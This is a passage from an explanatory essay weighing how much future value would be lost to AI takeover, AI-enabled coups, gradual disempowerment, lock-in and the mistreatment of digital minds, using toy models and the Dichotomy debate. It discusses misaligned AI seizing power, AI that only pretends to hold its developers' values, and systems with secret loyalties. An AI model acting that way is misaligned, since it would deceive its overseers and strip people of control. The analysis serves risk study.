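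Suppose that 1% of an AI civilisation's computing power runs conscious workers, and that this share produces 1% as much value as it would if used to create the best possible lives. On a linear view, the civilisation retains 0.01% of the possible value, a loss of 99.99%. On the bounded view with N₀ at 1, the civilisation does as much good as 10¹⁸ well-used star systems, so almost nothing is lost. But minds built for work might feel pain or fear, since those feelings can guide behaviour. If their lives were bad on balance, the loss would exceed 100% on either view.

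Greenblatt thinks humans are likely to produce more deliberate value than misaligned AI would, even if few of them try. He imagines that altruists who want to do as much good as possible control 10% of resources, while everyone else competes for status. The status-seekers might pay high prices for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and sell computing power in distant galaxies cheaply to the altruists, who would then end up with most of it. AI systems could make a similar trade after a takeover if some of them cared about good lives and others wanted something else.

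Barnett objected that selfish consumption can be valuable, because an AI that gives itself intense happiness does as much good as one that creates the same happiness in somebody else. He also thought that AI systems might be more utilitarian than humans. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create vast numbers of others, so they will use most resources inefficiently by utilitarian standards.

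Even an AI that wanted to fill space with good experiences might preserve little of the future's value. Greenblatt guesses that two agents with this goal could easily disagree so much about which experiences are best that, by one agent's standards, the other would produce only 1% as much value with the same computing power. If an AI used every star system for the experiences it thought best, someone who disagreed with it that much would consider 99% of the possible value lost.

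Another participant in the debate offered a model in which humans hold 1,000 of a million possible sets of values, including yours. An AI that weighted all human values equally would give yours a weight of one in 1,000. A misaligned AI with 1,000 sets chosen at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of including yours, so on average it would give your values a weight of one in a million.

If you care only about the share of resources devoted to your values, both futures are near-total losses compared with the best feasible one, but the takeover still destroys 99.9% of what the human-run future would have achieved. Barnett replied that, under the model, ordinary changes between human generations would also be bad, since nobody knows what future people will value. His critic accepted that such changes could be bad, but expected future humans to have far more in common with people today than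 misaligned AI would.

### What AI systems might learn from human data

Like Grace, Barnett expects training on human data to give AI systems values close to human ones. He thinks a misaligned AI's preferences would roughly match those implicit in its training data, so even an AI that took over might want some things that people consider good.

He acknowledges that an AI can understand human concepts without caring about them, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's desires convincingly without sharing them. Human writing also contains a wide range of values. One participant in the debate over kindness objected that a model able to imitate any human mind could act like the Buddha in some circumstances and like Stalin in others, so it matters which values would guide it once it had power.

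Researchers can ask current models what they value and watch how they choose between options. Consistently kind answers would be evidence against the idea that training produces essentially random aims. They would be much weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would use 20 billion galaxies, because a model that had only learned to please its developers could give the same answers.

A model's choices over a long plan may also differ from its answer to a single question. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines a model that chooses options in proportion to how strongly it prefers them, so it sometimes picks one it likes slightly less. If preserving Earth took many steps, the model could abandon the plan at any of them. With a 90% chance of continuing at each of 50 steps, it would finish only about 0.5% of the time, even though it would choose to preserve Earth 90%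 of the time when asked once.

A more capable AI might also revise its values as it thought about them. An AI with a real concern for humans might decide that some improved version of humanity deserved its help more than existing people. One participant in the kindness debate speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a mind extremely good at producing internet text. Such an AI might create a future that people found worthless, even though it had learned its concern from them.

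Greenblatt asks what preferences training would have given to AI systems that seize power. Developers will probably try to train AI not to seize power, so a takeover would be evidence that part of the training had failed. The AI might still have most of the values its developers intended, or it might only have pretended to have them.

Suppose an AI devoted 10% of its resources to something people consider good and used them half as efficiently as possible. On a linear view, it would retain 5% of the best feasible future's value, so the loss would be 95%, just short of near-total. If the AI left out one essential part of value, as in Yudkowsky's examples, it might retain almost nothing. On the bounded view with N₀ at 1, the 5% would equal 5 × 10²⁰ well-used star systems, far more than enough to reach the maximum, as long as the AI did no great harm with the other 90% of its resources.

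### Other civilisations

Aliens might eventually reach some of the same galaxies as a civilisation from Earth. If they used those galaxies well, humanity's failure to do so would destroy less value than in an otherwise empty universe. But an AI that took over Earth might settle the galaxies first and keep the aliens out.

Suppose people could create 100 units of value by settling all the space within reach. Suppose also that if nobody from Earth settled it, aliens would eventually use 40% of it half as well as people would, creating 20 units. An AI that took over and made nothing good or bad itself could then leave anywhere from 0 to 20 units, depending on how much of that space it left for the aliens.

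| What happens | Value if an AI or people from Earth could keep aliens out | Value if aliens keep their 40% regardless |
|---|---|---|
| People settle all the space they can | 100 | 80 |
| Humanity dies out and leaves no AI | 20 | 20 |
| AI settles all the space it can | 0 | 20 |

If aliens keep their 40% regardless, the takeover reduces the future's total value from 80 points to 20, a loss of 75% instead of 100%. This total includes the value the aliens create. Greaves's scale counts only the difference that humanity makes, so on that scale the takeover still destroys all the value at stake, which is now 60 points instead of the 100 there would be without aliens.

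If the AI can keep the aliens out, the takeover is worse than extinction, because it also prevents the 20 points of value they would have created. With extinction as zero, the best future is worth 80 points and the takeover −20, so the takeover loses 125% of the best future's value. If the AI produced 10 points of value, the takeover would still be worse than extinction here, but it would be better than extinction if there were no aliens.

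These differences can disappear on bounded views. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe and the aliens' 40% brings value close to it, humanity's loss hardly matters as long as the aliens survive. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, nothing the aliens achieve can make up for the loss.

Trade with other civilisations could save some value even if the AI never made room for them. A civilisation that wants happy minds might offer an AI something in exchange for creating some, directly or through acausal trade. Both could gain if each cared more about part of the other's territory than its owner did. If such deals led the AI to use 5% of its resources as well as possible, and value scales linearly with resources, the loss would fall to 95%. However, the other civilisation might have to give up some good uses of its own resources.

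Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for a different outcome. The second condition could easily fail, because some trading partners might want humans to live freely, but others might prefer stored copies of their minds or a carefully managed zoo. An AI could also carry out threats for someone else, perhaps by making people suffer, and Greenblatt notes that the results could be worse than death.

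In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that one common argument for cooperating with distant agents has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely, but he finds it plausible that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. A participant in the kindness debate noted that humans in other versions of history could arrange a rescue only if some of them had kept control of their own AI. If almost every civilisation loses control, few agents will be both willing and able to trade for humanity's survival.

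## AI outcomes that would destroy only part of the future's value

AI could make the future permanently worse even if people, or some of them, stayed in charge. A small group could use AI to seize power, people could gradually lose influence without a takeover, or a society could use AI to make its mistakes permanent.

### Seizing power with AI's help

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and a coup can fail because too many of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises three dangers from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to an institution. AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI good enough at strategy, cyber-warfare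 or weapons design to carry out a coup.

For example, a head of government might replace most of the army with AI systems that take orders directly from his office. He could then cancel elections and dismiss any commanders who objected. Strikes would not stop him if the economy no longer depended on the strikers' work.

A coup in one country damages only the part of the future that the country would control. Suppose the country eventually holds 30% of space, and its dictator uses that territory a tenth as well as the country would have without the coup. If all other territory is used as well as the country would have used its own, the coup destroys 27% of the future's value on a linear view.

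The loss could be much larger if the country dominated the world. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a company or country that built superintelligence first might become something like a world government, because its leaders would decide whom the AI obeyed. A country could also outgrow its rivals without fighting them if it claimed unowned resources in the solar system, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

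A world dictator could in principle create anything from the best future to the worst. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives some reasons to expect bad results. People who seek and win absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also doesn't have to hear opposing arguments or compromise with people who hold other moral views. He might not need a police state, because he could design new generations to support him.

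Putting one person in charge makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose that any ruler has a 20% chance of using resources as well as possible and otherwise creates nothing of value. On a linear view, a single dictator leaves a future worth either 100 or 0. If 100 independent rulers each held 1% of space, the expected value would still be 20, but the future would almost certainly be worth between 8 and 32. A dictator could also produce a middling future, for instance by spending a fifth of his resources on other people's welfare and the rest on monuments to himself.

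### Whether a human dictator would be better than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life often still does, whereas developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor AI systems far more closely than society can monitor people. AI systems also seem less likely than humans to torture anyone out of sadism or revenge, which matters a great deal if some futures are worse than extinction.

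However, we should compare the humans and AIs that would seize power, and these are probably worse than average. Davidson draws two bell curves to show how this could reverse the ranking. In a version with invented numbers, each human or AI has a score for how well they would use the future, and anyone who scores below 30 seizes power. The standard deviation is 10 for humans and 30 for AI systems, because we know much less about what future AI will value.

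| | Average score | Share that would seize power | Average score of those that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 2% | 26 |
| AI systems | 60 | 16% | 14 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that would take over are worse than the humans who would.

Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on what they would do with the power. If that respect were unrelated to how they would use power, the averages among those who seized it would stay at 50 and 60. He therefore thinks, as Greenblatt does, that an AI could seize power and still have fairly good goals.

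Davidson's optimism relies partly on how AI models behaved in early 2025, when the final stage of training concentrated on making them helpful, harmless and honest. He expects later models to spend far more of their training on automatically scored tasks such as programming. This could teach them to care about making steady progress and using resources efficiently, and an AI that cared only about such things might create almost nothing of value. He still expects some concern for people to remain, and thinks such AI systems could create a lot of value even if they wasted large parts of the future. That loss would be partial, but it would be nearly total if Yudkowsky is right that slightly wrong values ruin nearly everything.

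In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people had previously concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. The commenter also noted that the claim in the title is only that human takeover *might* be worse. Both claims could be true if most human dictators would do better than AI but a few would do much worse.

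An attempted human takeover could also end in AI takeover. Someone using AI to stage a coup has to trust it with weapons and can't let many people check what it is doing, so a misaligned system would have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody seizes it. Businesses replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. As people earn and spend a smaller share of the economy's income, businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments that no longer depend on citizens' work and taxes have less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people believe and vote for. Each change makes the others harder to resist, so people might keep the right to vote long after it stopped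 giving them much influence.

Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would have little left to bargain with. They regard it as a possible existential catastrophe that could even end in extinction. Making AI obedient might not prevent it. Their co-author David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI systems could follow the wishes of particular people or groups while civilisation still moved towards something nobody wanted, probably growth for its own sake.

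How much value this destroys depends partly on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and power shrinks, but they may still become richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose people and AI-run businesses each start with half of the economy, and people's income grows by 5% a year while the businesses' income grows by 30%.

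| Years | People's income, compared with the start | People's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 26% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 11% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 1.4% |

After 20 years, people are almost three times as rich but hold only a tiny share of total wealth. If everyone then divides up space in proportion to wealth, and the businesses create nothing of value with their share, people retain at most 1.4% of the best feasible future's value on a linear view. If they divide it after five years instead, people could retain 26%.

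Gradual disempowerment therefore tends towards a near-total loss on a linear view unless something stops people's share from shrinking. A law guaranteeing them a fixed share could stop this, if they still had enough power to enforce it. The loss would also be smaller if the businesses kept serving people, or if the AI systems running the businesses had good lives. On the bounded view with N₀ at 1, people need far less than 1.4% of space to come close to the ceiling, so absolute disempowerment is the main danger.

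### Flawed values and the treatment of digital minds

A society could avoid both dictatorship and disempowerment and still make its moral mistakes permanent. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older generations die and younger ones replace them. *Persistent Path-Dependence* raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way. If so, it could stop once people can choose what their children and their AI systems will value. If people had been able to do this in 1700, they might have produced generation after generation that saw nothing wrong with slavery.

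People may also become able to alter their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could choose to be permanently certain of their faith, and social pressure could lead more ordinary people to make themselves incapable of doubting popular opinions. Some of these changes would last because they remove any wish to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to go on obeying.

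Digital minds could suffer from such a mistake on an enormous scale. Companies might create them as workers and design them to want the work. If the law treated these minds as property, their owners would have a strong financial interest in keeping it that way, and the minds would have no vote. Because they were designed to be content, they might never complain, and later generations might see no reason to change the law.

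The size of the loss would depend on how many digital minds there were and how good their lives were. Suppose that 99% of all minds are digital, every life counts equally, and the other 1% have ideal lives. If the digital minds' lives are 60% as good as they could be, the loss is about 40%. If they are 10% as good, the loss is about 89%. If they are slightly bad, at −20% on the same scale, the loss is about 119%. Because quality of life can vary continuously, lasting mistreatment could easily cause an intermediate loss, but only if the digital minds' lives remained worth living.

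### How AI could make an outcome permanent

Dictatorships and moral codes have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how AI could remove many of these sources of change. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. A locked-in feature can still change, as long as the range of likely outcomes stays narrow.

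*Persistent Path-Dependence* recounts their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. Build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, and have them stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
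4. Restart the original from time to time to check whether the goals of the working copies have changed.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it.

Backups make accidental loss extremely unlikely. If there are ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10²⁰. If the survivors replace any lost copies, the chance of losing them all within a billion years is only about one in 10 trillion. These figures would be irrelevant if an enemy could attack every site at once, or if the original contained an error. The plan also requires developers who can reliably give an AGI the goal they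 intend. If they fail, the AGI meant to enforce the constitution may take over instead.

Individual rulers might not need a constitution. If Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him closely, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would also face few disruptive inventions and could predict most natural disasters in time to prevent them.

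A regime doesn't need all of this technology from the beginning. MacAskill describes a government that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Doubling the length of each period is not enough if the risk of losing power stays the same in each one. With a 10% risk per period, the regime would have only a 4% chance of surviving the 30 periods needed to last about ten billion years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

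*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Others are less sure that anything short of extinction would last so long. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century could be the most important in history. Lock-in also doesn't have to be bad. A constitution that permanently protected free debate could help people find and correct mistakes.

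### The first division of space

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack once technology is mature. An attacker would have to hit specific targets from light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust clouds. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture. If defence is that much easier, even a weak group could keep its territory indefinitely, and the first division of space would largely determine how much each group ends up with.

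The advantage probably grows with distance. A projectile that leaves a star four light years away at 90% of the speed of light arrives about five months after the light from its launch. The same projectile launched from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim at where the target will be millions of years later, so defenders could protect their settlements by keeping them moving.

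Distances are much shorter around Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, space transport and tracking objects in space now favour attackers. This is compatible with the claim about distant stars, but it suggests that a group could win a conflict near Earth and then prevent its rivals from sending spacecraft anywhere else.

Groups could divide up other star systems soon after an explosion in AI-driven technology. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the sun's total output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. If whoever arrived first could keep the territory, the groups with the most power at the time would take nearly everything. An auction would favour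 the richest, and a carefully designed scheme could still rest on mistaken principles. Groups could trade territory later, but what they could offer would depend on what they received at the start.

On a linear view, this route most clearly allows a partial loss. If groups that use space as well as possible receive 60% of it, and the others create nothing good or bad, 40% of the value is lost. Other splits are also possible, and this is one of the main arguments against Dichotomy. However, if attack were easier than defence, the most aggressive group might eventually conquer everyone else, and the value of the whole future would depend on what that group wanted.

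### Disasters from which civilisation recovers

AI could also contribute to a disaster that kills billions without causing any lasting change in who holds power or what people value. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a virus, or a faulty military system might start a nuclear war. If 90% of people died, about 800 million would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the middle of the 18th century. If their descendants rebuilt civilisation after 1,000 years and then settled space as humanity would have done anyway, the delay would destroy only about a millionth of the future's value, by Bostrom's calculation. The deaths themselves would be one of the worst things ever to happen, but they would be a very small loss compared with the value of all the lives that might follow.

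The lasting loss is larger if the disaster makes permanent collapse more likely or leaves survivors with worse values. In the invented figures below, permanent collapse destroys all of the future's value, and worse values destroy 20% of it.

| Share of people killed | Chance of permanent collapse | Chance of lasting worse values, if civilisation recovers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1.1% |
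| 90% | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |

The death toll is a little over twice as high in the second row, but the chance of permanent collapse is 50 times as high. Bensinger distinguished sharply between the two death tolls because of this kind of jump. There is no such jump between losing 40% and losing 90% of the future's value, because those percentages already include all the consequences.

With these figures, civilisation usually recovers and loses almost none of the future's value, but occasionally it collapses and loses all of it. Recoverable disasters therefore tend not to destroy an intermediate share of that value, unless they damage the survivors' values or institutions.

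After an attack with an engineered virus, people might accept constant surveillance and emergency rule, and the government would have good reason to keep both for as long as someone could make another virus. If it used that time to entrench its power, it could become a permanent dictatorship. *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing "sub-extinction catastrophes" as one way to steer civilisation towards a better path.

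Even a disaster that killed everyone might leave some value if other civilisations count. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the same part of space at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, this part of space would have a 25% chance of staying empty. Human extinction would then destroy 25% of its expected value, if these other civilisations created as much value as humans would have.

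## Whether possible futures are almost all very good or nearly worthless

Even if AI takeovers leave almost nothing of value, a future without a takeover could be worth anything from 0 to 100. The claim that humanity gets something close to the best feasible future if it avoids catastrophe, and almost nothing if it doesn't, therefore goes well beyond the claim about takeovers. Bostrom and Beckstead discussed this wider claim in 2013.

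### Bostrom's exchange with Beckstead

Beckstead accepted that the long-term future matters enormously, but denied that this alone makes reducing existential risk the best way to improve it. Some lasting features of society are accidents of history. For example, the US Constitution is now hard to change, but the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one. Improving features like this might do as much good in expectation as preventing catastrophes.

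Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes being stuck forever in a radically worse state. In a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many scenarios are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously, people need a more complicated calculation.

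He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many civilisations that are good enough might keep getting closer to the best course. He offered the second reason only as "a thought", and accepted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees in some scenarios, which would make the outcome vary by degrees too.

Beckstead agreed that a key question is whether civilisations that survive long enough end up close to the best possible outcome. But he thought people would need to be highly confident that they do before concluding, from the size of the future alone, that reducing existential risk matters more than other lasting improvements.

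### How MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, turns Bostrom's remark into a precise claim called Dichotomy. The claim concerns the probability distribution of the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, this distribution is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with a substantial share of the probability at low or near-zero value, another substantial share at high value, and little in between.

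The clause about actions makes the claim much stronger. Suppose that without a treaty on the ownership of space, every likely future is worth either 1 or 95. Dichotomy would still be false if the treaty could reliably produce a future worth 60.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this two-cluster picture as an implicit assumption behind Maxipok. Concentrating on catastrophes also makes sense only if people can change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and if differences within each cluster are small. For example, if futures in the low cluster are worth 0–2 points and those in the high cluster 90–100, moving from the low cluster to the high one gains at least 88 points, while improving a future within its cluster gains at most 10.

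MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject all of them. The first is that good-enough societies drift towards the best one. The second appeals to bounded views, on which value has a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, almost any surviving civilisation might come close to it. The third is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that a future without them is nearly worthless by comparison.

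### Whether good-enough societies drift towards the best one

MacAskill and Assadi compare drift to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, societies above some ethical threshold might move towards the best possible form, while those below it move towards a future of almost no value. If reaching 1% of the possible value were enough to reach 90% eventually, surviving civilisations would end up with either at least 90% of that value or less than 1%.

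This takes time, which matters if people lock in their institutions early. In a simple invented model, a civilisation worth at least 1 closes half the gap between its value and 100 each century, while one worth less than 1 loses half its value. A civilisation that starts at 5 reaches 52.5 after one century and about 94 after four. If it adopts an unchangeable constitution after the first century, it stays at 52.5. The model produces two clusters, near 0 and near 100, only if lock-in happens late or still allows improvement.

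In an extreme version of the argument, nearly all surviving civilisations become almost the same. This might happen because people all discover what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards one form. But that form need not be ideal. If every surviving civilisation ended up at 10 on the scale, futures would still cluster, but the survivors would have lost 90% of the best feasible future's value.

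Any such convergence is hard to believe in if an immortal dictator rules. No rival could replace him, so evolutionary pressure would not constrain him, and society would take whatever form he preferred. He might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would inevitably change his aims, he could protect them by refusing to hear the arguments.

A society without a dictator could fail in similar ways. People might never work out what is good, they might care more about themselves or an ideology than about what is good, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on their moral beliefs. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that cultural evolution would make one result inevitable, because future people will probably understand its pressures and could cooperate to resist them.

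### What extremely rich people would spend their money on

Economic growth might push people towards moral aims even if their characters stayed the same. The argument represents a person's preferences as:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Since f is strictly concave, each extra unit spent on oneself adds less than the one before. Since g is roughly linear, each extra unit spent on moral aims adds about as much as the last. Once someone is rich enough, an extra unit adds more when spent on moral aims, so they will devote all further wealth to those aims.

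For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be 0.001 × y. Another unit spent on oneself adds about 1/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 1,000. The person therefore spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral aims. Someone who cared a tenth as much about morality would switch after 10,000 units.

| Total wealth | Moral share if g(y) = 0.001 × y | Moral share if g(y) = 0.0001 × y |
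|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

With cosmic resources, even a weak wish to do good would therefore be enough to direct nearly all of space to moral aims, if nearly everyone has such a wish.

However, some selfish aims may have no natural limit either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. If each unit spent on galaxies adds 0.0011 to the person's utility and each unit spent on moral aims adds 0.001, the person will spend every extra unit on galaxies, however rich they become. A weak moral preference therefore determines how extra resources are spent only if no other unlimited preference is even slightly stronger.

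Competition can also turn limited desires into unlimited demand. Someone who wants to be richer than as many people as possible can fully satisfy that desire by becoming the richest person alive. But if many people want to be the richest, each has a reason to overtake whoever is ahead, and no total amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

People who do spend almost everything on moral aims may also be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to their favourite god. The argument gives a reason to expect that the rich will have moral projects, but not that those projects will be valuable.

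A commenter on the paper thought that people's moral projects might still become similar. Some people want to do whatever is right but aren't sure what that is. If they share their evidence, theorems about rational agreement suggest their beliefs about what is right should converge, and so should the futures they try to create. The commenter contrasted them with people who simply want to help chickens or cows, whose aims would stay different whatever they learned.

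Those theorems assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, but people who disagree about morality often don't. The commenter's argument also doesn't show that the shared conclusion would be correct. If everyone agreed on a mistaken view, the future could be uniform and worth very little.

### Dividing resources among groups

MacAskill and Assadi think two general objections count against Dichotomy even if one of the arguments for it is right. The simpler one is that different groups may control different parts of space. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, if there is such a thing. On a linear view, even if valorium were thousands of times better than anything else, the future's value would depend on how much of space the groups making it controlled.

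The objection also applies to societies whose values drift, since some groups might be above the ethical threshold and others below it. Individuals might also spend some of their wealth on themselves, some on worthwhile moral projects and some on mistaken ones. People with better values could gain slightly more influence before anyone settles space, which would make the future slightly better without preventing any drastic loss.

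On a bounded view, the division matters less, unless some groups create suffering and badness has no floor.

The same commenter doubted that the future would contain many lives worse than death, because beings who preferred to die could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. This argument is less convincing for digital minds, whose owners might be able to prevent them from switching themselves off.

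The commenter also argued that dividing space among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy. Good and bad uses would average out, so most futures without extinction would have a similar total value. The table shows this for groups with equal shares, each of which has an independent 50% chance of using its share as well as possible and otherwise creates nothing of value.

| Number of groups | Range containing at least 95% of futures |
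|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 0 or 100 |
| 10 | 20 to 80 |
| 100 | 40 to 60 |
| 10,000 | 49 to 51 |

With one group, futures fall at the two extremes, as Dichotomy predicts. With ten groups, they spread across most of the scale. With 10,000, surviving futures cluster tightly around 50, so extinction at 0 and survival at 50 form two peaks. The commenter thought the average would then be hard to influence, and that avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

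The result assumes that groups have equal shares and independent chances of using them well. If one group held 40% of space, 600 others held 0.1% each, and each had a 50% chance of using its share well, futures would cluster around 30 and 70 out of 100, depending on what the largest group did. Groups from the same civilisation would probably share some of their culture and use similar AI systems, which would make their chances less independent. If a typical group's chance of using its share well is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, even with a million groups.

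It also matters whether anyone can change groups' chances of doing well. If better education before the division raised each group's chance from 50% to 55%, the whole cluster would move up by five points. Shared influences like this could move futures into the middle of the scale, which dichotomy rules out.

Another commenter thinks that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, and doubts that people will find them without comprehensive reflection. On this view, the future is worth little if that reflection doesn't happen. If it does, the future's value depends mainly on the share of resources that people use in line with that reflection's conclusions. So even someone who accepts one of the main arguments for Dichotomy can expect a future of intermediate value.

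### Averaging over uncertain distributions

The other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best uses of resources are. People should therefore average over several possible distributions, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If only some of them have two clear clusters, the average will usually put some probability in the middle.

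The more confident one is in Dichotomy, the less probability one gives to futures of middling value. In a hypothetical example, Dichotomy gives a 20% chance of a future worth 0–2 and an 80% chance of one worth 90–100, while the alternative spreads probability evenly from 0 to 100.

| Confidence in Dichotomy | Chance of a future worth between 2 and 90 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 8.8% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

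Someone who is 99% confident in Dichotomy can, for most purposes, treat the future as either very good or nearly worthless, but someone who thinks Dichotomy is at most 50% likely cannot. Whether this simplification is reasonable therefore depends on how confident people should be in Dichotomy, and MacAskill and Assadi think they should doubt it deeply.

They also note that if the best futures are far more valuable when Dichotomy is true, it could still describe the average taken over both the case where it is true and the case where it is false. For example, the best feasible future might be worth 10,000 units if Dichotomy is true and 100 if it is false. Every future in the second case would then fall in the lowest 1% of the combined scale. Someone with 50% confidence in Dichotomy would assign a 60% chance to a future near the bottom and a 40% chance to one near the top, with nothing in between.

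One reason to expect this difference in stakes depends on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Perhaps societies will fail to converge only if moral realism is false, and perhaps less is then at stake morally. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people might fail to converge even if moral facts exist. Future leaders who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources irrevocably before hearing it, and others might not care enough about morality to do what it requires. The first commenter questioned whether less is at stake if moral realism is false, because some philosophers who reject it still insist that they ought to help the poor, and that this would be true even if they didn't want to.

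Bounded views do not create the exception either. Under each method of comparing theories that MacAskill and Assadi examine, the best future on a bounded view with a reasonable ceiling is no better than the best future on an unbounded view, and under some methods it is worse.

The claim about the best uses of resources adds support for the exception because, if true, it makes the best futures much more valuable under some methods. But those methods can also give extreme theories too much influence. And if groups divide space, the future can still have an intermediate value, however good valorium is.

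### A weaker claim about lock-in

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has worked with MacAskill and Ord on how to compare theories of value, objects on an online forum that the paper attacks an unnecessarily strong form of Dichotomy. He finds that form fairly implausible to begin with, and guesses that Bostrom would not have supported it in 2013 (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*).

Cotton-Barratt has more sympathy for a claim about lock-in. Some things that people could lock in would move civilisation away from the best outcomes, with predictable long-term effects on its total value. He suggests that most of these would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without any such lock-in, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves.

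The weaker claim compares a future with harmful lock-in to one without it, and the latter need not be close to the best feasible future. If civilisation would otherwise reach 30, a harmful lock-in of this kind would leave less than 3. Unlike the strong form, the weaker claim therefore allows futures without harmful lock-in to vary widely in value.

A reader of Beckstead's 2013 essay had defended a similar idea, arguing that future people will be much more capable than we are, so they can repair most of the flaws they inherit. A flaw would last only if something enforced it, such as a tyranny with unbeatable technology, and the reader thought that this would already be an existential catastrophe.

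Beckstead conceded that people with the right values would probably notice and fix most flaws, but he suggested some that might survive. A constitution could unfairly favour certain groups and require too large a majority for reformers ever to change it. An early market could also divide up resources by wealth when the people most likely to use them well are relatively poor. Either flaw might make the future somewhat worse forever without ruining it.

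The division of space is the clearest exception to the weaker claim. Cotton-Barratt accepts that one civilisation might get half the universe and use it well while another wastes the rest. He claims only that most harmful lock-ins are drastic, which he thinks could still be enough to guide many decisions.

But counting kinds of lock-in can mislead, because some are much more likely than others. For example, a future worth 100 without lock-in might face ten possible lock-ins, of which at most one will happen. Nine would each reduce its value to 5 and have a 1% chance of happening. The tenth would reduce it to 50 and has a 20% chance. Only the first nine are existential catastrophes by Cotton-Barratt's standard, yet together they account for an expected loss of 8.55 points, while the tenth accounts for 10.

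### Near-total AI takeovers without Dichotomy

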